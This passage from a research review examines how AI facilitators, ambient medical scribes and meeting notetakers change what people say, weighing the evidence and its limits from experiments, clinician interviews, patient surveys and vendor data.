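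Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help (P < 0.001). The human facilitators and the reminder made no significant difference. The AI named a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators, which may explain why it helped. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of groups with the AI, compared with 39 percent of groups with no help.

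The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. Of the groups with the AI, 23 percent chose Eldoron, the right answer, compared with 31 percent of those with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent of those with the AI and 60 percent of those with no help would have chosen Eldoron. In their actual choices, facts about Myloria counted for almost twice as much as facts about Eldoron.

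Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result with 138 groups of three, each choosing the best of three candidates for a university post. After each message, a language model assessed whether it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue against an early consensus, and it sent no message if none of these seemed useful enough. In some groups its messages went to everyone, and in others each member had a private AI facilitator. The AI had no information about the candidates beyond what people said.

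| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | All members' facts favoured the same wrong option | Members' facts favoured different candidates |
| How to judge the options | Members decided how much each fact mattered | Most "exceptional" ratings wins |
| What counted as correct | A majority chose the best option | All three members chose the best option |
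| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with an AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% |

Córdova and colleagues attribute their result to the design of their facilitator, which could challenge a premature consensus and chose when to speak. Their task was also easier, because members didn't all begin by favouring the same wrong candidate, and once they had shared the facts they only had to count.

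Counting a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate may also have made the effect look larger. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with an AI as in groups without one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right. That matters to a jury that must be unanimous, but not to a board that decides by majority. Comparing how often at least two members chose the best candidate would show how much of the gain remains under majority rule.

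The AI facilitators improved groups' decisions more than their sharing of private facts. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when the AI wrote to the whole group and 1.9 when it wrote to each member privately. Only the increase with the shared facilitator was statistically significant. The private facilitators improved decisions just as much, so they may have helped members use the facts they had rather than reveal more of them. People preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked that everyone was getting different messages.

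In both experiments, the groups without a facilitator also typed into a chat that the researchers recorded, so the results don't show how an AI changes a conversation that would otherwise be unrecorded. Participants also took no risk by mentioning a candidate's publications or a city's weather. In the reputation models, people hold back facts that make them look bad, and an AI that asks "Red, what do you know?" may have more trouble getting them to share those facts.

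### An AI that drafts the agreement

The strongest case for an AI in a deliberation comes from political questions, on which there is no correct answer for it to know. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that looks for a statement a divided group can accept. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It works in four steps:

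1. Each member of the group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft, and the system uses its predictions to choose among them.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the AI revises it.

The 5,734 people in the experiments, all in the UK, preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56 percent. The lead is modest, but even matching human mediators would be useful, because they are expensive and can work with only a few groups at a time. People's views also moved closer together after the deliberation.

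The revised statements in these experiments included criticisms from the minority, so the AI did not just repeat the majority's opinion, as an AI rewarded for agreement might. The researchers also included groups that exchanged opinions without a mediator, because people might have converged simply from reading one another's opinions. No comparison can show that the shared view was better, since there was no correct answer to check it against.

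Philosophers and political scientists have objected to the aim of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that seeking consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining opinions all build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political decisions.

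Volpe's objection matters most when a group has to choose. Suppose a hospital board is split over whether to close a ward. An AI looking for a statement everyone can endorse might propose that "patient safety must come first", which both sides already believed. The board might widely approve the statement but would still have no decision about the ward. The researchers' later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), describes the AI's statements as proposals that people can criticise, approve or reject, and as a starting point for further discussion rather than binding policy.

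*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. People sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. Respondents were only stating their intentions, and they hadn't seen what an AI mediator produces. But if sceptics stay away from a real deliberation, the mediator can't include their objections, and the group will agree more easily.

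## Doctors and patients with an AI scribe in the room

Patients who distrust an AI scribe may ask the doctor to switch it off, but they still have to talk to the doctor, whereas people who distrust an AI mediator can stay away from the deliberation. Researchers have sat in on hundreds of visits with AI scribes and interviewed the people involved, so they have observed AI listeners more closely in medicine than in most other settings.

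### Thinking aloud for two listeners

For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in and around Toronto in late 2024. The researchers shadowed five in their clinics and asked the other twelve to describe a typical visit. All 17 had used a scribe, most for less than six months.

A scribe works only from sound, so doctors who used to examine a knee in silence began to describe what they were doing and finding. Some also ended the visit with a spoken summary that was mainly for the scribe but that the patient heard too. Ten of the 17 doctors said that their scribe had led them to explain more in ways that helped patients understand, though nobody asked the patients. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar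 comment from one of the 18 New York clinicians in the study, who felt "forced to speak out loud a lot" and thought it was probably for the better.

These doctors changed how they spoke for the AI scribe's benefit, which had a useful side effect, and they taught their patients to do the same. One Toronto doctor tells patients who say it hurts "over here" that the microphone doesn't know where that is. Another says the location aloud for them, as in "Oh, right there on your medial left knee", and suspects that patients find this a little crazy.

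Doctors sometimes want to record a thought without the patient hearing it. A doctor who types can write down a suspicion during the visit, but one who uses a scribe has to say it aloud or add it later. One doctor told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and afterwards wrote "Large, non-mobile, fixed-to-chest mass is concerning" in the note. Another waits until the patient has left before adding that the patient has "very significant health anxiety". The scribe probably didn't make either doctor less frank with the patient, since a tactful doctor would have kept quiet anyway. But it did delay the writing, and one doctor wondered whether they would remember everything by the end of the day.

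Most of the Toronto doctors leaned towards talking as they always had and correcting the note afterwards. The change in their speech was therefore limited and varied from patient to patient.

In intensive care, doctors discuss patients with a whole team on ward rounds. One doctor interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* expected to set out plans more systematically if trainees, nurses and a scribe were all listening. This predicted change resembles how FOMC members came to meetings with more prepared remarks after they learned of the transcripts.

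### More small talk, or less

One Toronto doctor chats more with patients now that an AI scribe is in the room, explaining, "I can't schmooze and type at the same time". *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 general practitioners (GPs) in the Netherlands for two days without a scribe and two days with one. One GP became less likely to make small talk because the summaries got worse when the conversation wandered.

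The Dutch GP's reason may disappear as the software improves. In *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, Ursin and Salloch (2026) worry that, in the longer term, doctors and patients will gradually drop whatever doesn't seem "recordable". They concede that medical notes have always left out pleasantries, but they are concerned about the conversation itself, where a remark about a patient's wife moving out might explain months of headaches. Two doctors' habits are too little evidence to tell which way most visits are going.

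### Patients who object, and patients who say less

Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who were less willing to disclose things with the scribe on. One man with a sensitive problem didn't want it recorded even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man didn't want "somebody else" to form an opinion of him. Some of another doctor's patients agreed to the scribe but later, in a vulnerable moment, asked to have it turned off.

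These patients told their doctors that they objected, but a patient who leaves the scribe on and doesn't mention his drinking gives the doctor no sign that he is holding back. Doctors' accounts are therefore likely to miss the cases that matter most, and Huang and colleagues interviewed no patients.

Some doctors decide for the patient by not mentioning the scribe when they expect a difficult visit, and some of the New York clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about who wouldn't like it. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a study of health workers other than doctors and nurses, one clinician would probably leave the scribe off for patients with delusions about listening devices. A colleague who treats eating disorders at first asked only selected patients, but found that openness "hasn't been a barrier". A doctor quoted in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of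 ambient listening scribe technology* welcomed the scribe in conversations about domestic violence because it allowed better eye contact.

Using the scribe only in some visits probably protects candour where patients are most likely to hold back. It also makes visits with and without the scribe hard to compare, because the more sensitive visits tend to be the ones without it. The Toronto researchers left the room whenever a patient didn't want them there or the doctor chose not to use the scribe. They saw only patients who had accepted both a researcher and the scribe, and these patients were probably among the least guarded.

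Asking for consent also leaves less time to talk. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes to explain the scribe to a new patient, in visits of 10 to 15 minutes.

### What patients expect to keep back

Lawrence and colleagues also surveyed 103 patients of the same New York health system who reported a visit with a scribe. Most (63.1 percent) said a scribe wouldn't change how they behaved at a routine physical examination. But 35.0 percent said they were likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8 percent about sexual health and 51.5 percent about illicit activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether mentioning something illegal in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

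These are stated intentions, and a patient in pain may tell a doctor she has known for years what she said in a survey app that she would hide. The survey also didn't compare AI scribes with ordinary typed notes, and people hid drug use from doctors long before scribes existed. One patient worried less about leaks than about the information being permanently on record, but a typed note is permanent too. The respondents were young for patients, averaging 37 years old, and 82 percent had at least a college degree.

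People were less willing to consent to the scribe when they were told more about it. Of 103 people, 81.6 percent agreed to it after a brief description, but 55.3 percent agreed when the description included the AI's features, how the data would be stored and which companies were involved. That is 27 fewer people, or about a third of those who had agreed after the brief description.

Far fewer people refuse in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California in which fewer than 0.5 percent of patients turned down a scribe when clinics used standard notices or a spoken explanation. Perhaps people care less about data storage when they are ill than when they are filling in a survey. They may also never hear the details, or find it hard to refuse. One New York physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" If many patients agree only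 out of politeness, a clinic with almost no refusals could still have patients who are careful about what they say.

Other surveys taken before a visit found similar reservations among smaller shares of patients. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026), Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller questioned patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 whose answers they analysed, 29.6 percent agreed that they would be less open about their concerns and 44.4 percent disagreed. The share who agreed might be higher in a sexual health clinic, because patients with fractures seldom have secrets to discuss. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, a survey at an academic medical centre that had not yet introduced scribes, 13 percent of the 1,330 comments about concerns expressed unease about being recorded, and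 39 percent were about whether the notes would be accurate.

### What patients report afterwards

Patients who have just had a visit with a scribe are mostly content. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, analysed answers from 2,202 Stanford patients. The scribe had been helpful according to 70.1 percent, and 73.6 percent wanted their clinician to use it again, while 18.9 percent did not. The survey left out patients who had refused the scribe, and its response rate is unknown. About 60 percent of respondents were 70 or older. In the English fracture clinic, by contrast, patients over 60 were the most likely to prefer no AI at all (8 out of 21), although they answered before a visit. The Stanford patients weren't asked whether they had held anything back.

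The Dutch researchers interviewed 48 patients about how a scribe affects what people say. Most patients and GPs thought that a scribe could make it harder to talk about subjects such as domestic violence, addiction or mental health, but most patients said that it hadn't inhibited them personally. People may overestimate how much a scribe bothers others, or may not like to admit that it bothers them.

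A simpler explanation for some of their calm is that most of the Dutch patients hadn't noticed the microphone or the scribe during the visit, and some GPs usually didn't explain the scribe. These interviews are therefore weak evidence about patients who know that a scribe is running.

Several studies compared visits with and without a scribe. The table gives their main results for contact between doctor and patient.

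| Setting and measure | Without scribe | With scribe | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore hospital: share of visit with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | Yes |
| Singapore hospital: length of visit | 11.5 min | 10.9 min | No |
| Hawaii clinics: clinician definitely "listened carefully" | 92.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Emergency departments: top rating for taking time to listen | 76.6% | 82.0% | Yes |
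| Emergency departments: top rating for recommending the clinician | 75.0% | 77.6% | No |

The Hawaii figures come from Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, and cover clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60 percent of their notes. More than nine in ten patients were already giving the best answer, so there was little room for improvement. But the clinicians' own rating of how far they could give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, the source of the emergency figures, adjusted for known differences between the visits, but not for anything missing from its data. In the Dutch study, patients' ratings of communication, barriers to it and their emotions after the visit were essentially unchanged.

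None of these ratings measures how candid patients were. A woman who decided not to mention her drinking can truthfully report that the doctor listened carefully. Unchanged satisfaction is good evidence that scribes don't spoil visits for most patients, but it shows almost nothing about what those patients left out.

The same is true of studies that use actors. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, clinicians were delighted that they could "forget paper, forget computer, forget everything" and pay attention to the person in front of them, but the patients were actors with no secrets of their own to protect.

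### Timing the visit, or recording the talk

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore study, comes closest to a direct comparison of behaviour. Trained observers sat in on 169 visits with nine clinicians who were experienced in using a scribe their hospital had built. Each clinician held one clinic session with the scribe and one without, and the observers timed how long the clinician looked at the patient. Eight of the nine made more eye contact when using the scribe.

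The gain in eye contact was modest, at roughly 24 seconds per visit. It rose from about 8.0 minutes (69.6 percent of an 11.5-minute visit) to about 8.4 minutes (77.1 percent of a 10.9-minute visit). The clinicians chose which sessions the observers saw and which one used the scribe, and they knew they were being timed. None of the 39 patients the hospital surveyed said they were uncomfortable with the scribe. But the hospital didn't require doctors to ask for explicit consent, because the software stored no audio, and doctors could exclude patients they thought unsuitable for the survey, such as those who had just had bad news.

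Tan and colleagues timed clinicians' activities but didn't analyse what anyone said. A Duke University study planned to do that, according to its registry entry, *Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes*. The researchers planned to audio-record clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, then count patients' questions, clinicians' reflective statements (which show that they have been listening), and how often clinicians responded with empathy when a patient gave them an opening. The study enrolled 261 patients and is complete, but the entry gives no results.

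In the Duke design, every visit is recorded, with or without the AI scribe, so the comparison would miss any guardedness caused by the recording itself. It could still show whether clinicians respond better to patients when they don't have to type.

It is also a before-and-after comparison, a weakness that random assignment would remove. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly divided 238 doctors in 14 specialties into three groups to test two commercial scribes, but it measured time spent on notes, burnout and workload. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, another registry entry, describes a comparison of how patients rate communication with doctors assigned a scribe and with doctors assigned to work without one. A trial that randomly assigned scribes and also coded the conversations would combine the strengths of these designs.

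### More symptoms in the notes, fewer diagnoses

A scribe might also affect what the doctor decides. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Boston hospital systems. Some visits had an AI scribe, some had a human scribe, some had no scribe in the same period, and some had no scribe because they took place before AI scribes were introduced. The researchers matched the patients on their social and medical characteristics, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, estimate how much each note contained about psychiatric symptoms in six areas, such as mood, thinking and social life.

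The AI-written notes contained more psychiatric symptoms in all six areas. Yet only 14 percent of visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral to mental health care, compared with 17 percent of visits with a human scribe or no scribe, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026). Across about 5,000 visits with an AI scribe, that difference is roughly 150 patients.

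After adjustment for other differences, the odds of such a step were 0.83 times as high with an AI scribe as in unscribed visits from the same period (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). With a human scribe they were 0.97 times as high (0.85 to 1.11). Dividing one by the other compares the AI scribe with the human one:

0.83 / 0.97 = 0.86

On these estimates, most of the shortfall is specific to the AI rather than a result of handing over the note-taking, but the wide confidence intervals leave some doubt.

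Castro and colleagues suggest that automation makes clinicians less active, just as autopilot reduced pilots' proficiency. Some doctors' accounts support this. One Toronto doctor used to notice while typing that a note looked too short and wonder, "What bucket of questions did I forget to ask?" A New York physician described writing down symptoms as part of working out what was wrong. Ursin and Salloch counter that typing isn't thinking and that doctors relieved of it may have more attention for the diagnosis.

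The autopilot explanation doesn't easily explain the results with human scribes. They also take over the typing, yet visits with them led to about as many diagnoses and treatments as visits without a scribe. The explanation could still be right if human scribes keep the doctor thinking in some other way, for instance by asking what the diagnosis is, whereas an ambient scribe just listens.

Another explanation is that doctors choose when to use a scribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mental health is the main concern in 100 of 1,000 check-ups. Doctors diagnose or treat depression in 70 percent of those 100 and in 10 percent of the other 900, with or without a scribe. They turn the scribe on for half of the ordinary visits but for only 40 of the 100 sensitive ones. The shares of visits that lead to a diagnosis or treatment are then:

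with a scribe: (45 + 28) / 490 = 14.9%

without a scribe: (45 + 42) / 510 = 17.1%

On this explanation, most of the Boston gap would appear even though the scribe changed nothing. Matching patients on their medical characteristics should remove some of this effect, but not all of it if doctors go by a gut feeling that isn't in the patient's records. The human scribes are also evidence against this explanation, because a doctor might well keep a person out of a sensitive visit, but perhaps doctors who have human scribes use them for nearly everyone. Doctors who adopt a scribe may also have been less inclined to treat depression before they had one.

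The researchers could test for this kind of selection by calculating each doctor's rate of diagnosis and treatment over all visits, scribed or not, before and after the doctor got the scribe. Choosing which visits to scribe wouldn't by itself change this overall rate. If the rate fell more among doctors who got a scribe than among similar colleagues who didn't, selection couldn't be the whole explanation.

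Patients may also have held back, as a third of the New Yorkers expected to do about mental health, and doctors may have diagnosed less because they heard less. The extra symptoms in the notes seem to contradict this, but they may come from the software recording more thoroughly. One Toronto scribe made heartburn the primary diagnosis after a patient mentioned it in passing. By contrast, the Dutch GPs' notes listed about 20 percent fewer symptoms once the GPs had scribes. Notes are therefore a poor guide to what patients said.

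The Boston data are a better test, because every patient also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Patients who were holding back because of the scribe would report low mood on the form but not mention it aloud. With recordings of some visits, researchers could check whether that happened more often when a scribe was on.

Fewer diagnoses and treatments may not be bad. Only 5 percent of the patients had questionnaire scores indicating moderate or worse depression, so most of the diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals went to people below that level. Some of them may have been well because their treatment was working, and others may not have needed treatment. The notes don't show what happened to the patients afterwards.

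### Cameras in the paediatric emergency room

Some hospitals record children's resuscitations on video so that AI can document the procedures and assess the team. In the position paper *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) draw on other people's studies to argue that this changes the care itself. In one, on trauma video review, staff showed emotion less freely on camera, and the recording influenced their decisions. In another, there were 3.75 hand hygiene events an hour when clinicians were observed and 1.48 when they were not.

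Being watched made the clinicians clean their hands two and a half times as often, which is good for patients. De Masi and colleagues are more concerned that the AI will learn from staff on their best behaviour and treat that as normal practice. They also fear that staff will avoid unusual but appropriate decisions, or prioritise actions that look good on the record. In one survey they cite, about half of doctors opposed recording clinical encounters because they feared lawsuits.

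This evidence is mostly about cameras and human reviewers. One cited analysis found that people reported changing their behaviour less often for a video camera than for a human observer. None of it isolates the effect of the AI, and a team trying to save a child may forget about the camera sooner than a patient describing an affair forgets about the scribe.

Consent is also harder to get than in a family doctor's office, because parents can't weigh data policies while their child is in danger. De Masi and colleagues propose that the hospital record first, then contact the family within 48 hours and let them allow or refuse each use of the footage separately. Until the family answers, the strictest limits would apply. Staff would need a say too, because the recording can be used to monitor them or to help them learn from their own work, depending on who controls it.

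They want hospitals to compare how teams communicate with and without recording. Since the unrecorded teams can't be filmed, someone would have to stand in the room during both kinds of resuscitation, as the observers did in Singapore, and count how often a nurse questions a dose or a junior doctor asks the leader to stop.

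## Workplace meetings with an AI notetaker

Nobody seems to have observed ordinary office meetings and counted objections with and without an AI notetaker, the way observers in Singapore timed doctors' eye contact with and without a scribe. The evidence from offices consists of interviews, surveys, software companies' usage data and one researcher's diary. Several of these sources have something to sell, so it matters who asked the questions and whom they asked.

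### Fifty employees in three countries

Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed 50 American, Chinese and German employees about software that analyses recorded meetings. The interviews revealed five tensions:

- employees or managers controlling the data
- privacy or transparency
- lower or higher psychological safety
- learning or evaluation
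- trust in AI or trust in people.

Recording a meeting could lower psychological safety because a clumsy remark stays on file, but it could also raise it, for example for someone whose colleagues tend to take credit for her ideas. Fifty interviews can show that employees see both possibilities, but they can't establish which is more common or how much either changes what people say.

The tension between learning and evaluation fits the results of Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, so two very different methods suggest that employees care what a recording is for.

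Cardon and colleagues propose four ways for a company to manage these tools: surveillance, benevolent control, meritocratic and social contract. The four differ in whether employees or managers have control and in how safe or risky the tools are. The researchers prefer the social contract because they think it encourages the fullest discussion of how the company uses the tools. They base this recommendation on interviews, and a company would have to try the approach to find out whether people speak more freely under it.

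According to *Are You Recording This?*, by the consultancy Korn Ferry, leaders' biggest concern about recording meetings is lost candour, especially an unwillingness to challenge ideas. Peter McDermott of Korn Ferry says people are in "presentation mode" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. His colleague Danielle Smith has seen job candidates and interviewers ask for a meeting not to be recorded. She adds that candidates often mention their age, marriage or children, which recruiters aren't supposed to ask about. If recording makes a recruiter stop asking about children, people say less, but the hiring is probably fairer.

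### What independent surveys asked

*AutoMeet*, a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, includes a survey of 41 people that asked for reasons not to record meetings. Twelve replies mentioned personal or confidential data. Four said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas, and four said that it preserves statements people didn't mean to be final. These numbers are small, but the question was open-ended, so others may have felt inhibited without mentioning it.

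In a larger survey, the law firm Kolmogorov Law questioned 500 employed US adults through an online panel on 8 July 2026. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* (2026) reports that 33.4 percent had been in work meetings with an AI notetaker, and another 22.4 percent couldn't say whether they had been recorded. Of the 167 people who had been in such meetings, 34.7 percent said someone had always asked their permission, 25.1 percent had never been asked and just saw the bot appear, and 3.6 percent found out only afterwards.

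Kolmogorov Law, a law firm with an interest in finding that workers want lawyers, reports that 29 percent would consult one or join a class action if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent. Its figures on permission are more useful here. Someone who learns about the notetaker afterwards can't have been guarded because of it. Of the 22.4 percent who don't know, some may talk as freely as ever and others may treat every meeting as recorded. The firm published nothing on whether people spoke differently.

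Software Finder, a website for comparing software, found that 19 percent of 1,000 full-time professionals used AI to take meeting notes. This is compatible with the law firm's 33.4 percent, because one person's notetaker records everyone on the call.

Fortune (2025) reported that three in ten respondents to a Software Finder survey had skipped a meeting because they expected an AI to take notes. Of those who had, 41 percent said the software had missed important context. The true share could be higher, since people who relied on the summary may never have learned what it left out. Absent colleagues depend on the summary, so a speaker who wants to reach them has a reason to phrase points in a way the software will capture.

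### The figure of 84 percent

Fellow's *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025) reports that 84 percent of respondents change what they say when an AI notetaker is present. Fellow sells a notetaker and advertises it as the secure choice, so it benefits if readers worry about other notetakers.

Fellow doesn't state how many people it surveyed, how it found them or how it worded the question. It reports that 41 percent of respondents worked in IT and 31 percent in operations, where many people's jobs include protecting data. Three-quarters of respondents used a notetaker, about four times the share in Software Finder's survey, so they weren't typical workers. It's also unclear whom the 84 percent describes, because Fellow attributes the figure to all respondents in one place and to notetaker users in another.

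People who "modify what they say" could be suppressing objections, but they could also be swearing less or pronouncing a client's name carefully so that the software spells it correctly. Fellow interprets the change as awareness rather than discomfort, but the opposite reading is equally well supported. The figure also has no comparison condition, and many people would probably say they modify their speech when a colleague takes minutes.

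The number has spread anyway. Korn Ferry writes that 84 percent of professionals "filter comments or talk differently" when an AI tool is recording them. It gives no source, but this looks like Fellow's figure, now applied to professionals in general and reworded with the stronger "filter".

In a better survey, a random half of respondents would report whether they had left something unsaid in their last meeting with an AI notetaker, and the other half would report the same about their last meeting with a person taking minutes. If 40 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second said yes, about ten percentage points might be due to the notetaker. People may have used notetakers in less sensitive meetings, though, so the comparison would also need to account for what the meetings were about.

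### Women's airtime in 159,870 meetings

Read AI, which rates meetings for engagement, has data on both what people did and what they reported. *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, Hinds's analysis for the company, used data from 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings over 60 days and inferred people's gender from their first names. Women spoke for about 9 percent longer than their share of the participants would predict.

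The headline of Read AI's *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) left out the adjustment for how many women were present, although the text of the press release included it. Davis, in *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, wrote simply that women contributed about 9 percent more than men. That is a different claim. Suppose that four of the ten people in a meeting are women and that they take 9 percent more airtime than their 40 percent share:

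women: 40% × 1.09 = 43.6%

men: 100% − 43.6% = 56.4%

The men still do most of the talking. Hinds's wording could also mean that the average woman speaks 9 percent longer than the average man. The women's share would then be 42.1 percent, still less than half.

On either reading, the figure doesn't show that AI made women speak more, because Read AI's software was present in every meeting. Hinds writes in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work* that she can't say AI caused the shift, because she doesn't know what the same meetings would have looked like without it. Read AI's press release nevertheless credits AI with redistributing power at work.

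The implied comparison is with older research, much of it on faculty meetings and scientific conferences, in which men talked more. Companies that buy software to measure speaking time may already be trying to share it fairly, and their video calls may differ from conferences in other ways. Women may also have hosted more of these meetings, and hosts tend to talk more. Comparing different people in different settings can't separate these explanations from an effect of AI.

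Hinds suggests that people think more about how much they talk when they know their words are being recorded. As evidence, she cites hybrid meetings, where people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as remote participants, after adjusting for the number in each place. She thinks those in the room are less aware of the AI and slip back into old habits. But people in the room find it easier to join in than remote participants do, so the gap would probably exist without any AI.

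Not all the results suggest that women gained influence. Women were 19 percent more likely than men to turn off both camera and microphone, which Hinds treats as a sign of withdrawal. Managers spoke only about 3 percent more than other staff, but again there were no meetings without AI for comparison.

A large sample makes a figure more precise but doesn't supply the missing comparison. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* had only seven groups, but it could compare their speaking times with and without Emily's coaching. Read AI could run a much stronger test by showing talk-time figures to a random half of its customers' teams and hiding them from the rest. This would measure the effect of the figures, though not of the recording. To measure the effect of recording, a video platform's customers could assign a notetaker to some meetings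 at random, and the platform could log only who spoke and for how long in meetings with and without one.

### One man's log of his own conversations

*I, Robot?*, the seven-month diary, gives the most detailed account of someone becoming guarded. Its lead researcher, Tobias Weinberg, lost much of his ability to speak as a teenager and types on his phone to talk to people. An app logged his side of every face-to-face conversation, 19,764 messages, so that he and his colleagues could train a language model to suggest phrases in his style.

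Weinberg swore less freely, made fewer dark jokes and avoided gossiping with the doorman. He describes the change as automatic, like not swearing in front of children. No employer would read the log, so fear of a manager can't explain his caution. With close friends he sometimes held back a joke because he didn't want the model to learn it from him.

His worry was reasonable. During the three months he used the trained model, it sometimes suggested intimate details of his life when he was with the wrong people. An employee might have the same worry about a company assistant that uses old meeting transcripts to answer questions, such as the one Microsoft is developing.

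This account comes from one person, who designed the study and expected to publish it. He had no similar record from before the logging began. He also sees each sentence in writing before anyone else does, so he has more chance to censor it than a person speaking aloud. But unlike any of the surveys, his notes come from the weeks when the change was happening and describe particular remarks that he held back.

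Weinberg noticed the self-censorship growing over the first two weeks, and he doesn't report whether it later faded. A short trial of notetakers could miss an effect that takes two weeks to develop, or make initial nerves look like a lasting change.

### Speaking for the summary

In October 2025, Evron and Schneier predicted that people would tailor their remarks to the notetaker by repeating points, timing them well, and using phrases that match the headings in a typical summary, such as "key takeaway" and "action item". They also expected contrasts like "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun", which a human listener may hear as spin but a summariser might record as the meeting's conclusion.

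Some people in the industry believe AI notetakers are already changing what workers say in meetings. Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* quotes executives at communications companies, including Alex Dukhovny of Intratem, who says workers deliberately work keywords into the conversation so that they appear in the summary. These executives see many customers, but none of them gives data to support their opinions.

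The prediction has two parts. The tricks have to work on the software, and people have to use them. Researchers have tested something close to the first part. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise debates in the European Parliament and checked how well each speaker came through. They needed a new method, because standard measures can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support, so long as the rest is similar. Their method works roughly like this:

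1. A language model summarises the whole debate.
2. The researchers extract from the summary everything it attributes to a particular speaker.
3. They compare that with what the speaker actually said, to see how much is missing and how much is wrong.

All five models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and politicians left of centre better than those on the right. The political gap came mostly from omissions rather than misquotation.

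Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. In a two-stage procedure, the model first summarised each speech separately, noting its issue, position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the results. This significantly reduced the advantage of speaking early or late in all five models, but the gaps between languages and parties remained.

At least part of the gap must come from how the models handle a long text, because the two-stage procedure used the same speeches and reduced it. Newer models may do better. Speaking order in a parliament isn't random, though, so politicians in the middle may also have had less to add.

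The study supports Evron and Schneier's advice about timing but didn't test their point about stock phrases. In an office, the manager usually opens and closes the meeting, so a summariser with the same bias would favour the manager and be most likely to omit a doubt that an engineer raises halfway through. If the engineer notices this, she has a reason to interrupt at the start or save her doubt for the end, when the team has less time to discuss it. A company could largely remove that reason by choosing software that first summarises each speaker separately.

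Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) describes an interview with a man who talked about early success at school and a later addiction connected with his family. A language model's summary reported only that his whole life had revolved around addiction. A similar summary of a meeting could report "I'd support this if we had two more nurses" as support. People who have been misreported this way may start speaking in short, unconditional sentences, adapting their speech to the AI even if they only want an accurate record.

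There is no evidence on whether people use the tricks for influencing a notetaker's summary. The nearest parallel is that listed companies used fewer negative words once investors' software was counting them. Employees have no published list of what gets a comment into the summary, but they receive one within minutes of each meeting and can learn from it by trial and error.

Both parts would be easy to test. Researchers could take real transcripts, move one objection to the beginning, middle or end, add or remove a phrase such as "key takeaway", and count how often the objection appears in the summary. A company could then randomly choose which teams receive AI summaries and count the same phrases in every team's recorded meetings. If the phrases became more common only in the teams that saw the summaries, people would be either performing for the software or picking up its language. Asking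 some teams to write down their main point beforehand would help separate the two, because people performing for the software would change how they make a point they had already planned.

### Recording without everyone's consent

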